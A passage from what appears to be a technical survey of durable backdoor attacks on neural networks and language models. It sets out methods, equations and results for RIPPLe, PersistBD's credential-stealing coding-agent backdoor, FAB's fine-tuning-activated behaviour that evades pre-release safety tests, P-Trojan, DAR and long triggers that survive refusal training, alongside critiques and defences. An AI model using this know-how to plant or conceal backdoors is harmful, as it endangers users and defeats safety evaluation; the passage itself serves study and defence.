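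There is also theoretical evidence that low curvature is not a reliable sign of safety. Granziol (2026) studied kernel ridge regression, an exactly solvable model of very wide neural networks. A cluster of mislabelled training points usually creates a spike in curvature that grows with the square of the attack's effectiveness. With nonlinear kernels, however, the spike can vanish when the points are near-duplicates, even though the attack stays effective. Granziol measures curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, so the proof does not apply directly to FT-SAM or FIP, but it shows that at least one kind of curvature test can miss an effective attack.

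Some defences do not depend on the backdoor lying in a sharp region of the loss surface. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) relies on the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. The defender reorders neurons to move a copy of the backdoored network into a distant but equivalent basin, then uses curved low-loss paths between the two positions to find weights without the backdoor. The width of the original basin should matter less because the defender moves far outside it.

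Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues find the parts of a language model that transmit the backdoor and repair only those. To find them, they combine Fisher information with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another to see which components change the output. They tested the method on poisoned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the same size that Zhao and colleagues attacked. BAD-BOOM smooths the model most where Fisher information is highest, so it could weaken the part of the search that relies on this curvature measure. Smoothing would not necessarily hide a component's effect on the output, which activation patching measures directly, but the defender may first need examples that trigger the backdoor.

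## Attacks that rehearse the user's fine-tuning

A flat region protects a backdoor against weight changes in many directions, including some that the user's training would never produce. An attacker who can guess roughly what that training will look like can take a more direct approach by simulating it before release and adjusting the weights until the backdoor works afterwards. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from controlled experiments, which can show how far the real fine-tuning can differ from the simulation before the attack fails.

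### A training problem with two levels

Ordinary poisoning looks for weights $\theta$ at which the backdoor loss $L_b$ is low at release. If $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ stands for the weights that the user's fine-tuning produces from $\theta$, a rehearsing attacker instead solves

$$\min_\theta\; L_b\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

while keeping clean accuracy after fine-tuning close to that of an honest model. One problem sits inside the other, because the attacker has to fine-tune each candidate $\theta$ before evaluating it.

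Meta-learning, which optimizes how a model will behave after further training, has the same structure. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) briefly describes a standard method, model-agnostic meta-learning. An inner loop takes a training step on one example, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the updated model does well on another example.

Suppose the simulated fine-tuning takes $k$ gradient steps on the clean loss at learning rate $\eta$, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the released weights is

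$$\nabla_{\theta_0}L_b(\theta_k)=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{k-1})\,\nabla L_b(\theta_k)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the clean loss at step $i$. For a model with a billion weights, each Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries. Software can multiply a vector by a Hessian without writing the matrix out, but this adds work to every simulated step, and the attacker also has to store or recompute the intermediate weights.

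First-order meta-learning replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. The attacker runs the simulated fine-tuning, computes the backdoor gradient at the end, and applies it to the starting weights without backpropagating through the fine-tuning steps.

This approximation ignores which changes fine-tuning will undo. For a single weight with clean loss $\tfrac12\lambda(\theta-c)^2$ and $\eta\lambda=0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the distance to $c$, so after 50 steps only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of any change the attacker made is left. The exact gradient shrinks by that factor, while the approximation treats the whole change as lasting. For a weight that does not affect the clean loss, the approximation is exact. It can still work overall because the attacker measures the loss after the simulated training, so a backdoor that the training removes still produces a large gradient.

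Pham and colleagues' Sequential Backdoor Learning attack also imitates the user's training in its second step, which uses clean data, but it does not optimise the starting weights for the result of that step.

### RIPPLe: looking one step ahead

An early attack of this type comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, who simplified the two-level problem to a single fine-tuning step. Such a step weakens the backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients conflict, so their method, RIPPLe, penalises that conflict:

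$$L_b(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;-\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta)\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the gradients are perpendicular, so it discourages conflict between them without rewarding alignment. An attacker without the user's data estimates $\nabla L_c$ on a similar public dataset. To save computation, the researchers treated this gradient as a constant, which ignores second-order effects.

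Before running RIPPLe, the attacker can perform "embedding surgery", which replaces the vector (embedding) that represents each trigger word inside the model. The attacker finds ten words strongly associated with the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews, and uses the average of their vectors in a model fine-tuned on clean data as the replacement. Because the triggers are rare words, fine-tuning on the user's data will seldom change their vectors.

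The main experiments used BERT and measured the share of negative film reviews that the trigger made the model classify as positive. When the attacker had the user's own data and the learning rate was 0.00002, plain poisoning reached 100%, so RIPPLe could improve only clean accuracy. The penalty helped when the attacker had only IMDb film reviews, where plain poisoning reached 14.5% and RIPPLe reached 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, however, plain poisoning also reached 100%.

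The differences are clearer under harsher fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and smaller batches. A clean model misclassified 6.3% of the triggered reviews in this setting.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Plain poisoning with surgery | RIPPLe with surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own | 39.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
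| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

Embedding surgery helped in every row of the results table. With Yelp and Amazon data, the gradient penalty, the part of the attack that anticipates fine-tuning, made the backdoor weaker than plain poisoning did when it was used without surgery. Its largest gain in percentage points came with IMDb, the dataset on which Kurita and colleagues had tuned the penalty's strength. It did better on toxic comments, where it raised the success rate by 7 to 17 points in all three data settings without surgery.

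Spam filtering was the hardest case to attack. The combined method made the filter accept almost 60% of spam emails when the attacker had the user's data. Plain poisoning got more spam through but ruined the filter.

The backdoor lasted no better when the researchers also poisoned the model at a learning rate of 0.00005 and with the smaller batches, so a mismatch between the attacker's and user's settings alone does not explain the drop at the higher learning rate. Predicting the effect of one small step gives little information about the effect of a long series of large ones.

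### Strengthening a backdoor in coding agents

PersistBD, a 2026 method, also looks one step ahead, but it rewards alignment. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* applies it to programming agents that already have a backdoor. When the agent reads a certain comment in the code, it issues a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. After the backdoor is in place, the attacker trains a LoRA adapter and merges it into the model before release.

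The objective has three terms. One lowers the backdoor loss and another preserves normal behaviour. The third evaluates the clean loss a small distance $\varepsilon$ away, in the direction $-\hat g_b$ that strengthens the backdoor:

$$L_c(\theta-\varepsilon\hat g_b)\approx L_c(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\hat g_b\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\hat g_b$ is the backdoor gradient scaled to length 1. The attacker computes it once and keeps it fixed. Lowering the left side pushes the product on the right upward, so steps that serve the clean task also tend to serve the backdoor. This requires no second derivatives. (Cui and colleagues seek the same alignment by optimising the trigger.)

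The developer then fine-tunes the model for 3,000 updates on tasks the attacker has not seen and continues with reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for solving programming problems.

| Model size | Alignment at release, ordinary → PersistBD | ASR after fine-tuning, ordinary → PersistBD | ASR after reinforcement learning, ordinary → PersistBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
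| 7 billion | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% | 20% → 76% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 36% |

The gains are large for the two bigger models, but the alignment measured at release does not reliably predict the final success rate. Alignment was positive in all three models, yet their success rates after 3,000 steps were well below 100%. The largest model had the best alignment but only half the success rate of the middle one. The gradients change during training, and the attacker measured them on different data from the developer's.

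Removing the alignment term brought the ASR to zero within the first pass through the clean data. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because the resulting model also issued the malicious command on 99% of inputs without the trigger. Clean training penalises that behaviour directly, so the backdoor might have vanished regardless of its gradients. In a better test, which compared variants with similar backdoor loss at release, the ASR after fine-tuning generally rose with alignment.

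### Anticipating other users in federated learning

A federated attacker can rehearse more accurately, because the protocol fixes how everyone else trains. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, simulate several rounds of honest updates and choose the malicious contribution that will still work after them. If the attacker submits $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ and the other $n-1$ participants submit $\theta_{0,j}$, the next model is

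$$\theta_1=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\theta_{\text{mal}}+\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\theta_{0,j}\Big)$$

Further rounds give $\theta_2,\dots,\theta_k$, all of which depend on $\theta_{\text{mal}}$. The attacker minimises the sum of the backdoor and clean losses over all $k$ models:

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{mal}}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[L_b(\theta_i)+L_c(\theta_i)\big]$$

The attacker cannot see the other participants' data, so it uses random batches of its own clean data in their place. It then differentiates through the simulated rounds instead of replacing the chain of derivatives with the identity. This is feasible for small networks and few steps. A simulation of five steps with ten users fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

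In the main experiments, the attacker took part in 50 or 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random, and training continued to round 2,000. The server limited the size of each update. The table shows the backdoor's average accuracy over the rounds after the attacker's last contribution, across five runs.

| Task | Ordinary attack | With anticipation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, data differing between users | 47.6% | 73.8% |
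| CIFAR-10, data spread evenly | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26.9% | 29.9% |

This measure reflects both durability and the attack's initial success, since a backdoor that starts stronger also has a higher average afterwards. When the attacker instead took part in consecutive rounds, enough for the ordinary attack to peak at 95% or higher, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 4 to 7 points. Anticipation therefore seems to help most when the attacker has few, scattered chances to implant the backdoor.

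Wen and colleagues tried simulations of up to 11 steps. Longer ones implanted the backdoor faster, but 9 steps gave the highest final accuracy. The simulation also had to resemble the real training. Using random noise instead of clean images to model the other users failed, while using 100 real images worked well, even though each honest user had 500.

The attack also outperformed Neurotoxin, but under conditions that disadvantaged Neurotoxin. Because participation was random, the attacker usually missed the previous round and had to estimate Neurotoxin's mask from its own data. The researchers designed their attack for servers that only limit update size. Rules that discard outlying updates or take the median of all updates were effective against it, but they noticeably reduced accuracy on the main task.

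### FAB: behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

The attacks described so far aim for a backdoor that works at release and keeps working. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rehearsal to produce a language model that behaves normally until the user fine-tunes it. In the main form of this attack, called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors), the input needs no trigger, so any question may set off the planted behaviour after fine-tuning. Because the behaviour is inactive before fine-tuning, a safety test at that stage can miss it even if the tester knows what to look for.

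The attacker minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{FT}_{50}(\theta)\big)+\lambda_3\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model shows the planted behaviour. The first term keeps the released model's outputs close to those of a clean model $\theta_r$. The second measures $L_{\text{adv}}$ after 50 simulated fine-tuning steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The third measures it after adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights.

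Even with the first-order approximation, 2,000 training steps require 100,000 simulated ones. For a model with 1 billion weights, training took three and a half hours, compared with just over one hour when the attacker simulated only one step each time. The amount of computation limited the experiments to models with at most 3 billion weights.

In the main test, the planted behaviour was to mention a fast-food chain in answers to ordinary questions. The users fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on data without such advertising.

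| User's training data | Phi-2: answers with the phrase | Llama 3.2 1B: answers with the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AlpacaGPT4 (general instructions) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 27.5% |

Clean models stayed at or below 0.1% throughout. The attack failed on AlpacaGPT4, although the attacker had rehearsed fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that training on such data directly counters the planted behaviour, since the model learns to answer general questions without advertising. Training on mathematics leaves the planted behaviour largely intact.

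The highest figure needs qualifying because the model had already seen some examples from the mathematics dataset before the user trained on it. The attackers' first round of training on Phi-2 gave weak results, so they trained it for another 4,000 steps and included those examples to preserve the model's abilities. They did not use the dataset in the simulated fine-tuning.

The attack also reduced general ability. Phi-2's score fell from 76.3% to 66.5% on science questions, from 54.3% to 48.2% on programming problems, and from 56.7% to 51.3% on school mathematics. It improved slightly on one of the seven benchmarks. The researchers consider these losses small. A user would notice them when comparing the model with the original, but might miss them when looking only at the attacked model's scores.

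FAB can also plant a backdoor that needs a trigger. In a variant for Llama 3.2 1B, the phrase appears only if the user has fine-tuned the model and the question contains a keyword. With the keyword, the rate rose from 0.1% at release to 68.1% after fine-tuning on programming. Without it, the rate never exceeded 0.4%. The persistence ratio would be 681, which shows that this measure is poorly suited to dormant backdoors.

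In another experiment, which bears more directly on durability, Phi-2 trained with a weak first term refused 95.8% of harmless questions at release. It still refused 76.7% after training on mathematics but only 16.5% after training on programming, while clean models refused 6.3% and 0.5%, respectively. Rehearsal may have made the refusals more durable, but the experiment did not include ordinary poisoning for comparison.

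*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the survey cited earlier, calls FAB the first attack that the user's own training activates. That may be true of language models, but related attacks on image networks date back to 2019.

### Training under random weight noise

The noise term in FAB has a simple effect when the noise is small. If each weight receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is

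$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\varepsilon)\big]\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. Training on this average favours low curvature across all directions, while sharpness-aware minimization targets the worst direction. Noise also costs far less than simulation, because it requires no inner training steps.

On Llama 3.2 1B, noise alone failed, with the phrase appearing in 0.2% of answers after each kind of fine-tuning. After medical training, the phrase appeared in 11.9% of answers with rehearsal alone and 40.1% with rehearsal and noise together. Averaged over many fine-tuning settings, noise multiplied the success rate by 2.5.

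FAB uses much larger noise than the formula assumes, and its first term suppresses the behaviour at the released weights themselves. As a result, the model behaves normally only in a small area around those weights, roughly the reverse of a flat region, and a modest change in almost any direction can bring the behaviour back. When the researchers added noise of size 0.5 to each layer, the phrase appeared in 0.6% of answers. The rate rose to 11.6% at size 1 and 99.1% at size 2. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, raised the rate to 91.8%, while 8-bit precision left it at 0.4%.

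The user can therefore test for the attack with little effort by running safety checks on a noisy or compressed copy of the model. This should work well for detecting advertising that appears in almost every answer. A tester would probably still miss the variant triggered by a keyword unless they knew the keyword.

### When real fine-tuning differs from the rehearsal

An attack that rehearses one kind of fine-tuning may not work if the user chooses another. Some developers face the same problem when they use meta-learning to build safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2025) that found such safeguards brittle when the user's training varies. But Gloaguen and colleagues argue that brittleness matters less to an attacker, because a published model is already a serious threat if it turns harmful for only some of its users, while a safeguard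 has to hold against every attempt to remove it.

They also tested variations directly, again with advertising on Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| User's fine-tuning | Medical | Programming | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default: AdamW optimizer, rate 0.00005, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
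| Rate 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Rate 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Rate 0.000005 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| LoRA adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

The table hardly supports Gloaguen and colleagues' description of this as strong robustness, because doubling the learning rate or changing the optimizer removed most of the effect. However, the behaviour persisted through longer training, and the default settings are close to those of a popular software library, which would leave many users vulnerable. Even a rate of 4% means an advertisement in one answer out of 25, compared with none from the clean model.

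The choice of rehearsal data mattered as much. Simulating fine-tuning on general instructions gave the results above, while simulating it on medical, programming or mathematical data reached at most 14.9% on any of the user's datasets. In each of these cases, the attack was weakest when the user trained on the same dataset the attacker had rehearsed with. The reason is unclear, but the attacker evidently does not need to know the user's data.

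Not all of these failures are evidence that triggered backdoors would fail. A dormant behaviour can fail because fine-tuning erases it or because fine-tuning never activates it. At the lower learning rates, the weights may not have moved far enough to leave the region where the model behaves normally. An ordinary backdoor does not need fine-tuning to activate it, so gentle fine-tuning would tend to leave it in place. Too little movement does not explain the failure at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the weights should move further than under the default.

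### Simulating several fine-tuned models

An attacker can guard against a wrong guess about the user's fine-tuning by simulating several outcomes. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does this for image networks that users adapt to new tasks. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean network and searches for one trigger that works on all of them but not on the original. The attacker then trains the network on the user's expected task and the backdoor together, and finally suppresses the backdoor, which the user's training later revives. The attacker uses the fine-tuned copies only to choose the trigger, and does not differentiate through the user's training to choose the weights.

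A trigger fitted to one simulated model was unreliable. Fitting it to more models helped, but most of the benefit came from the first five. In a network for classifying aerial photographs, the attack had an ASR near zero at release and 87% after clean fine-tuning. Networks that had learned the clean task better during poisoning tended to keep more of the backdoor (correlation 0.54). This fits the earlier finding that a network with little left to learn changes less during fine-tuning.

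When the user trained on a different collection of aerial photographs, the trigger still moved 87.5% of eligible images into the target class, compared with 17.9% for an image version of FAB. This comparison is weak evidence about the original FAB, because on the first collection the image version had an attack success rate of 97% before the user's fine-tuning, so it was never dormant, and its accuracy on the clean task was under 3%.

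Jin and colleagues also found that their attack can fail when the user fine-tunes on a different dataset from the one they prepared for. They prepared a network for users who would train it to read photographed house numbers, and after such training the trigger changed 45.2% of eligible predictions. After training on handwritten digits instead, it changed only 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same. They had prepared the trigger using several simulated models, which accounted for differences between training runs but not for a different kind of image.

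## Experiments on the choice of trigger

Most of the attacks above start with a given trigger and differ in where they store the backdoor or how they prepare the weights for later training. An attacker can also train the network in the ordinary way and look for a better trigger. The trigger determines which internal features carry the backdoor, and so how much clean training disturbs it. Clean training barely changes features that clean inputs seldom use. It makes much larger changes to features that clean inputs use all the time, but it also acts to preserve them.

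Some backdoors do share features with normal behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that make a language model switch languages. The trigger activated many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) that normally encode the output language. This reuse of existing parts of the model, instead of a separate module, may be why such backdoors are hard to remove.

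RIPPLe and BadEdit use rare words as triggers because training on clean text hardly affects them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, for backdoors planted during pretraining, an ordinary string worked better than a rare one. In a 4-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary string produced the malicious output in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts, and on 92.7% after further preference training and reinforcement learning. The figures for the rare string were 13.1% and 10.5%. Because the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, it is unclear from these results whether the rare trigger faded or the model never learned it well.

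### P-Trojan: aligning the trigger with the clean task

P-Trojan, the attack by Cui and colleagues, optimises the trigger to align the backdoor and clean gradients, whereas PersistBD optimises the weights for the same purpose.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for trigger tokens $\tau$ that maximise the cosine between two gradients:

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\; c(\tau),\qquad c(\tau)=\frac{G_b(\tau)^{\top}G_c}{\|G_b(\tau)\|\;\|G_c\|}$$

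$G_c$ is the average gradient of the loss on clean prompts. $G_b$ is the average gradient on the same kind of prompts with the trigger appended and the attacker's reply as the desired output. Both are gradients with respect to the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the prompt, not the weights. These vectors have far fewer entries than a model has weights, which makes the search computationally feasible. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker cannot adjust them in small steps, so the search uses gradients to propose replacements, calculates the cosine for a sample of combinations and keeps the best one.

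In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered examples in the usual way. Cui and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 40%.

### The bound on backdoor loss

Cui and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning has changed the weights by $\delta$:

$$L_b(\theta+\delta)\;\le\;L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\,c$$

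Here $\Delta$ is the maximum length of $\delta$, $G$ is the maximum length of the gradients at the last layer, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between those gradients. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss can curve upward, and $\upsilon$ converts gradients at the last layer into gradients for the weights.

The last term protects the backdoor and grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the harmful middle term grows with its square. The bound therefore rules out an increase in backdoor loss only as long as

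$$\Delta\le\frac{2\,\upsilon\,G\,c}{\beta}$$

With invented values of $\upsilon G=1$ and $\beta=10$, this limit on the safe distance is 0.04 for a cosine of 0.2 and triples to 0.12 for a cosine of 0.6. Even perfectly aligned gradients would extend it only to 0.2, so Cui and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the backdoor loss cannot rise in that case.

The proof also needs stronger assumptions than the theorem states. It treats fine-tuning as a single gradient descent step on the clean task, which poorly describes thousands of steps on other tasks. The theorem assumes a limit on how fast the loss changes, but the middle term requires a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes. The derivation also uses the same relation between weights and last-layer vectors for clean and triggered prompts, although that relation depends on the prompt. Two gradients can therefore be aligned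 at the last layer and still conflict in the weights.

The protective term also uses $G$, the maximum gradient length, when it should use the actual length of the backdoor gradient, which may be close to zero after successful poisoning. The bound explains why alignment might help, but it does not guarantee that a P-Trojan backdoor will last.

### P-Trojan's results

On the film-review task, an ordinary trigger of rare tokens had a gradient alignment of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. P-Trojan had an alignment of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish a relationship between alignment and durability, but Cui and colleagues also tested a trigger they had optimised only for attack success. The table gives the ASR at release and after the user fine-tunes on clean film reviews.

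| Model | Rare tokens | Optimised for attack success | P-Trojan | BadEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% | 69% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 54% |

The trigger optimised for attack success is the fairest comparison for P-Trojan, because it also started at a 100% success rate in every model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, after a second round of fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, its success rate was 15% to 29%, while P-Trojan's was 99% or 100%. This shows that P-Trojan's durability does not come from optimisation alone. However, Cui and colleagues do not report the other trigger's gradient alignment, so the experiment supports their explanation only indirectly.

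After both rounds, BadEdit's ASR on the two larger models was only 52% to 55%, but its persistence ratio was 98% to 100%, so its ASR was already low before the first round. On the smallest model the ratio was 74%, although the paper's text describes it as nearly perfect in all cases. The low initial ASR is consistent with the tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, where weight-editing attacks in general lost much of their effect on modern open models.

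Models backdoored with P-Trojan sometimes lost some ability. After both rounds of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B with the P-Trojan backdoor solved 41% of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.9% for a clean model and 54% to 55% for models with the other backdoors. When the user trained on mathematics and programming first and film reviews second, the P-Trojan model solved 57% to 58% and the ASR stayed at 98% or more. The order of training seems to explain much of the loss.

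### The role of replay

In the second round of fine-tuning, the two larger models received 2,000 clean film reviews alongside the mathematics and programming, a practice called replay that helps a model retain an earlier skill. The drop to 67% described earlier occurred when Qwen2.5-1.5B underwent full fine-tuning without replay. With replay, the ASR was 100%, even though none of the replayed reviews contained the trigger. Accuracy on film reviews was also higher with replay, at 87.8% compared with 80.8%.

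The alignment argument predicts this result. P-Trojan matches the trigger to the gradient of the film-review task, so further training on film reviews supports the backdoor, while there is no particular reason to expect training on programming to do the same. A user who keeps training on film reviews to maintain the model's original skill may also preserve the backdoor.

It also changes the meaning of the main test. Cui and colleagues call fine-tuning on the attacked task the worst case for the attacker. That may be true for an ordinary backdoor, but it should be close to the best case for P-Trojan, because the user trains on the same task the attacker aligned the trigger with. Their test on a five-level version of the film-review task, which also left the ASR at 100%, favours the attacker for the same reason. In a second experiment, they planted the backdoor in the mathematics task, and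 the ASR was 100% after both rounds, which shows that the method is not limited to classification. The run without replay better represents a user who has no interest in the original task, and in that run the ASR fell by a third.

### DAR: patterns that clean images already contain

Distillation on clean data is a different kind of test because the student does not inherit the teacher's weights. The student can learn a backdoor only if the teacher's outputs on clean images reveal it, which they do not for ordinary triggers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard attacks on ImageNet and found an ASR of at least 96% in the teacher and less than 1% in the student.

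Their own attack, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), uses a pattern that many clean images already contain. The attacker controls the teacher's training but changes only labels. It first reduces each image $x$ to a small set of features $\phi(x)$, either a patch in one corner or the low frequencies that describe broad variations in brightness and colour. It then looks for the value $p$ around which a share $\rho$ of the images lies most tightly:

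$$p^*=\arg\min_p\;Q_\rho\big(\{d(\phi(x),p)\}_x\big)$$

$Q_\rho$ is the distance from $p$ within which that share of images falls. Suppose five images have feature values of 1.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0, and the attacker wants to use 60% of them. The best centre is 2.1, because three images lie within 0.1 of it. The attacker gives those three images the target label and trains the teacher. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces the corresponding features of any image with $p^*$.

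Lee and colleagues relabelled 5% of the training images for the patch version and 3% for the frequency version. Clean images with these features also appear in the student's data, and the teacher assigns them to the target class. The student therefore sees examples of the backdoor's behaviour without receiving any artificially altered images.

With a ResNet-50 teacher and a smaller ResNet-18 student, the student's ASR was 96.23% for the patch and 96.65% for the frequency pattern. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a student with half as many channels, the rates were 94.83% and 98.96%, so the paper's summary figure of more than 96% holds in three of the four cases. Students with other architectures reached 85% to 96%. The attack also lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1% for the patch and 74.6% for the frequency pattern, while the four ordinary attacks left it at about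 76%.

An analysis of the networks' channels supports the explanation. Lee and colleagues identified the eight channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then ranked them against all other channels by their contribution on clean images. For ordinary attacks, the eight channels ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentiles. For DAR, they ranked above the 50th percentile in the teacher, so they contributed about as much as a typical channel on clean images.

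The attack's success can also depend on how the student is trained. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues gave imitation of the teacher a weight of 0.7 relative to learning the true labels. Reducing this weight to 0.5 lowered the patch version's ASR from 94.83% to 52.51%, but the frequency version still reached 94.82%. A user with trustworthy labels can therefore weaken the patch version by relying more on those labels.

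The backdoor reached the student even when distillation used photographs from another collection or computer-generated images, with an ASR of 94.76% or higher. It also transferred through a subset of 50 ImageNet classes that included the target class. When the subset excluded that class, the ASR fell to zero for both versions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the clean images that support the backdoor. But the relabelled images can come from any class, and those for the patch version were spread fairly evenly across classes, so removing one class should leave most of them. A simpler possible explanation is that a student trained on 50 other classes could not choose the missing one.

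### DAR under other defences

DAR's resistance to other defences varied. The table shows the ASR in the teacher networks after defences that could use at most 1% of the training images.

| Defence | Patch, ResNet-50 | Frequency, ResNet-50 | Patch, ResNet-18 | Frequency, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.2% | 99.8% | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 43.6% | 100% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
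| Pruning of unusually sensitive channels | 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial unlearning | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 65.7% |
| Fusion with a pruned copy | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Pruning sensitive channels removed the patch version completely, so a backdoor that survives distillation does not necessarily survive simpler defences. The frequency version was more durable, but plain fine-tuning almost eliminated it from the ResNet-18, though clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. The last row is weak evidence about DAR in particular, because fusion also left the four ordinary attacks above 90% on ResNet-50.

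Lee and colleagues suggest that the frequency version lasts longer because its pattern is common in some classes and rare in others. The pattern therefore overlaps with features that help the network recognise those classes, and a defence that suppresses these features also lowers clean accuracy. This explanation fits the ResNet-18 result but not the ResNet-50 one, in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and left the backdoor almost intact. Blurring or compressing the input had almost no effect on either version, which is unsurprising for a pattern of low frequencies, since blurring preserves them.

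All of these experiments used image models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its trigger combines several tokens that are individually common in the distillation data but rarely appear together. Each token alone slightly raises the probability that the teacher assigns to the harmful output, and the student learns this bias from ordinary text. These effects add up when all the tokens appear together. Because that rarely happens, someone reading the teacher's answers is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Its transfer to the student depends on the slight effect of each token, whereas the parts of the combined triggers in layerwise poisoning were harmless alone.

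### Long triggers under safety training

A trigger can also protect a backdoor by causing the model to represent triggered inputs very differently from clean ones. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, tested this with chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their backdoor makes a model answer such requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. The defender "realigns" the model by fine-tuning it on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals. For the Llama models, the fine-tuning data also includes 400 ordinary conversations.

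The table shows the ASR on 300 new harmful requests at release, after a medium amount of realignment and after a heavy amount.

| Model | A few random words | Many random words | Long coherent sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 94.7% → 2% → 0.7% | 92.3% → 76% → 51.3% | 96.3% → 92% → 25.3% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 97.3% → 7% → 2.7% | 98.7% → 52.3% → 25.3% | 99% → 91% → 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% → 2.3% → 2.3% | 91% → 88.7% → 70% | 96% → 81.7% → 72% |

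Long triggers lasted much longer in all three models. They are longer than the requests themselves, and the attacker divides them between the beginning and the end of the prompt. The short triggers appeared only at the end, so the table mixes the effects of length and position. A separate experiment on the 7B model shows that both matter. After light realignment, triggers of 20 to 30 tokens had an average ASR of 40% at the end of the prompt and 78.3% when split between both ends. Triggers of 60 to 70 tokens reached 76% at the end and 93.7% at both ends. Splitting a short trigger thus helped about as much as making it much longer. (Shortening the trigger also reduced the lifespan of ordinary backdoors in federated learning.)

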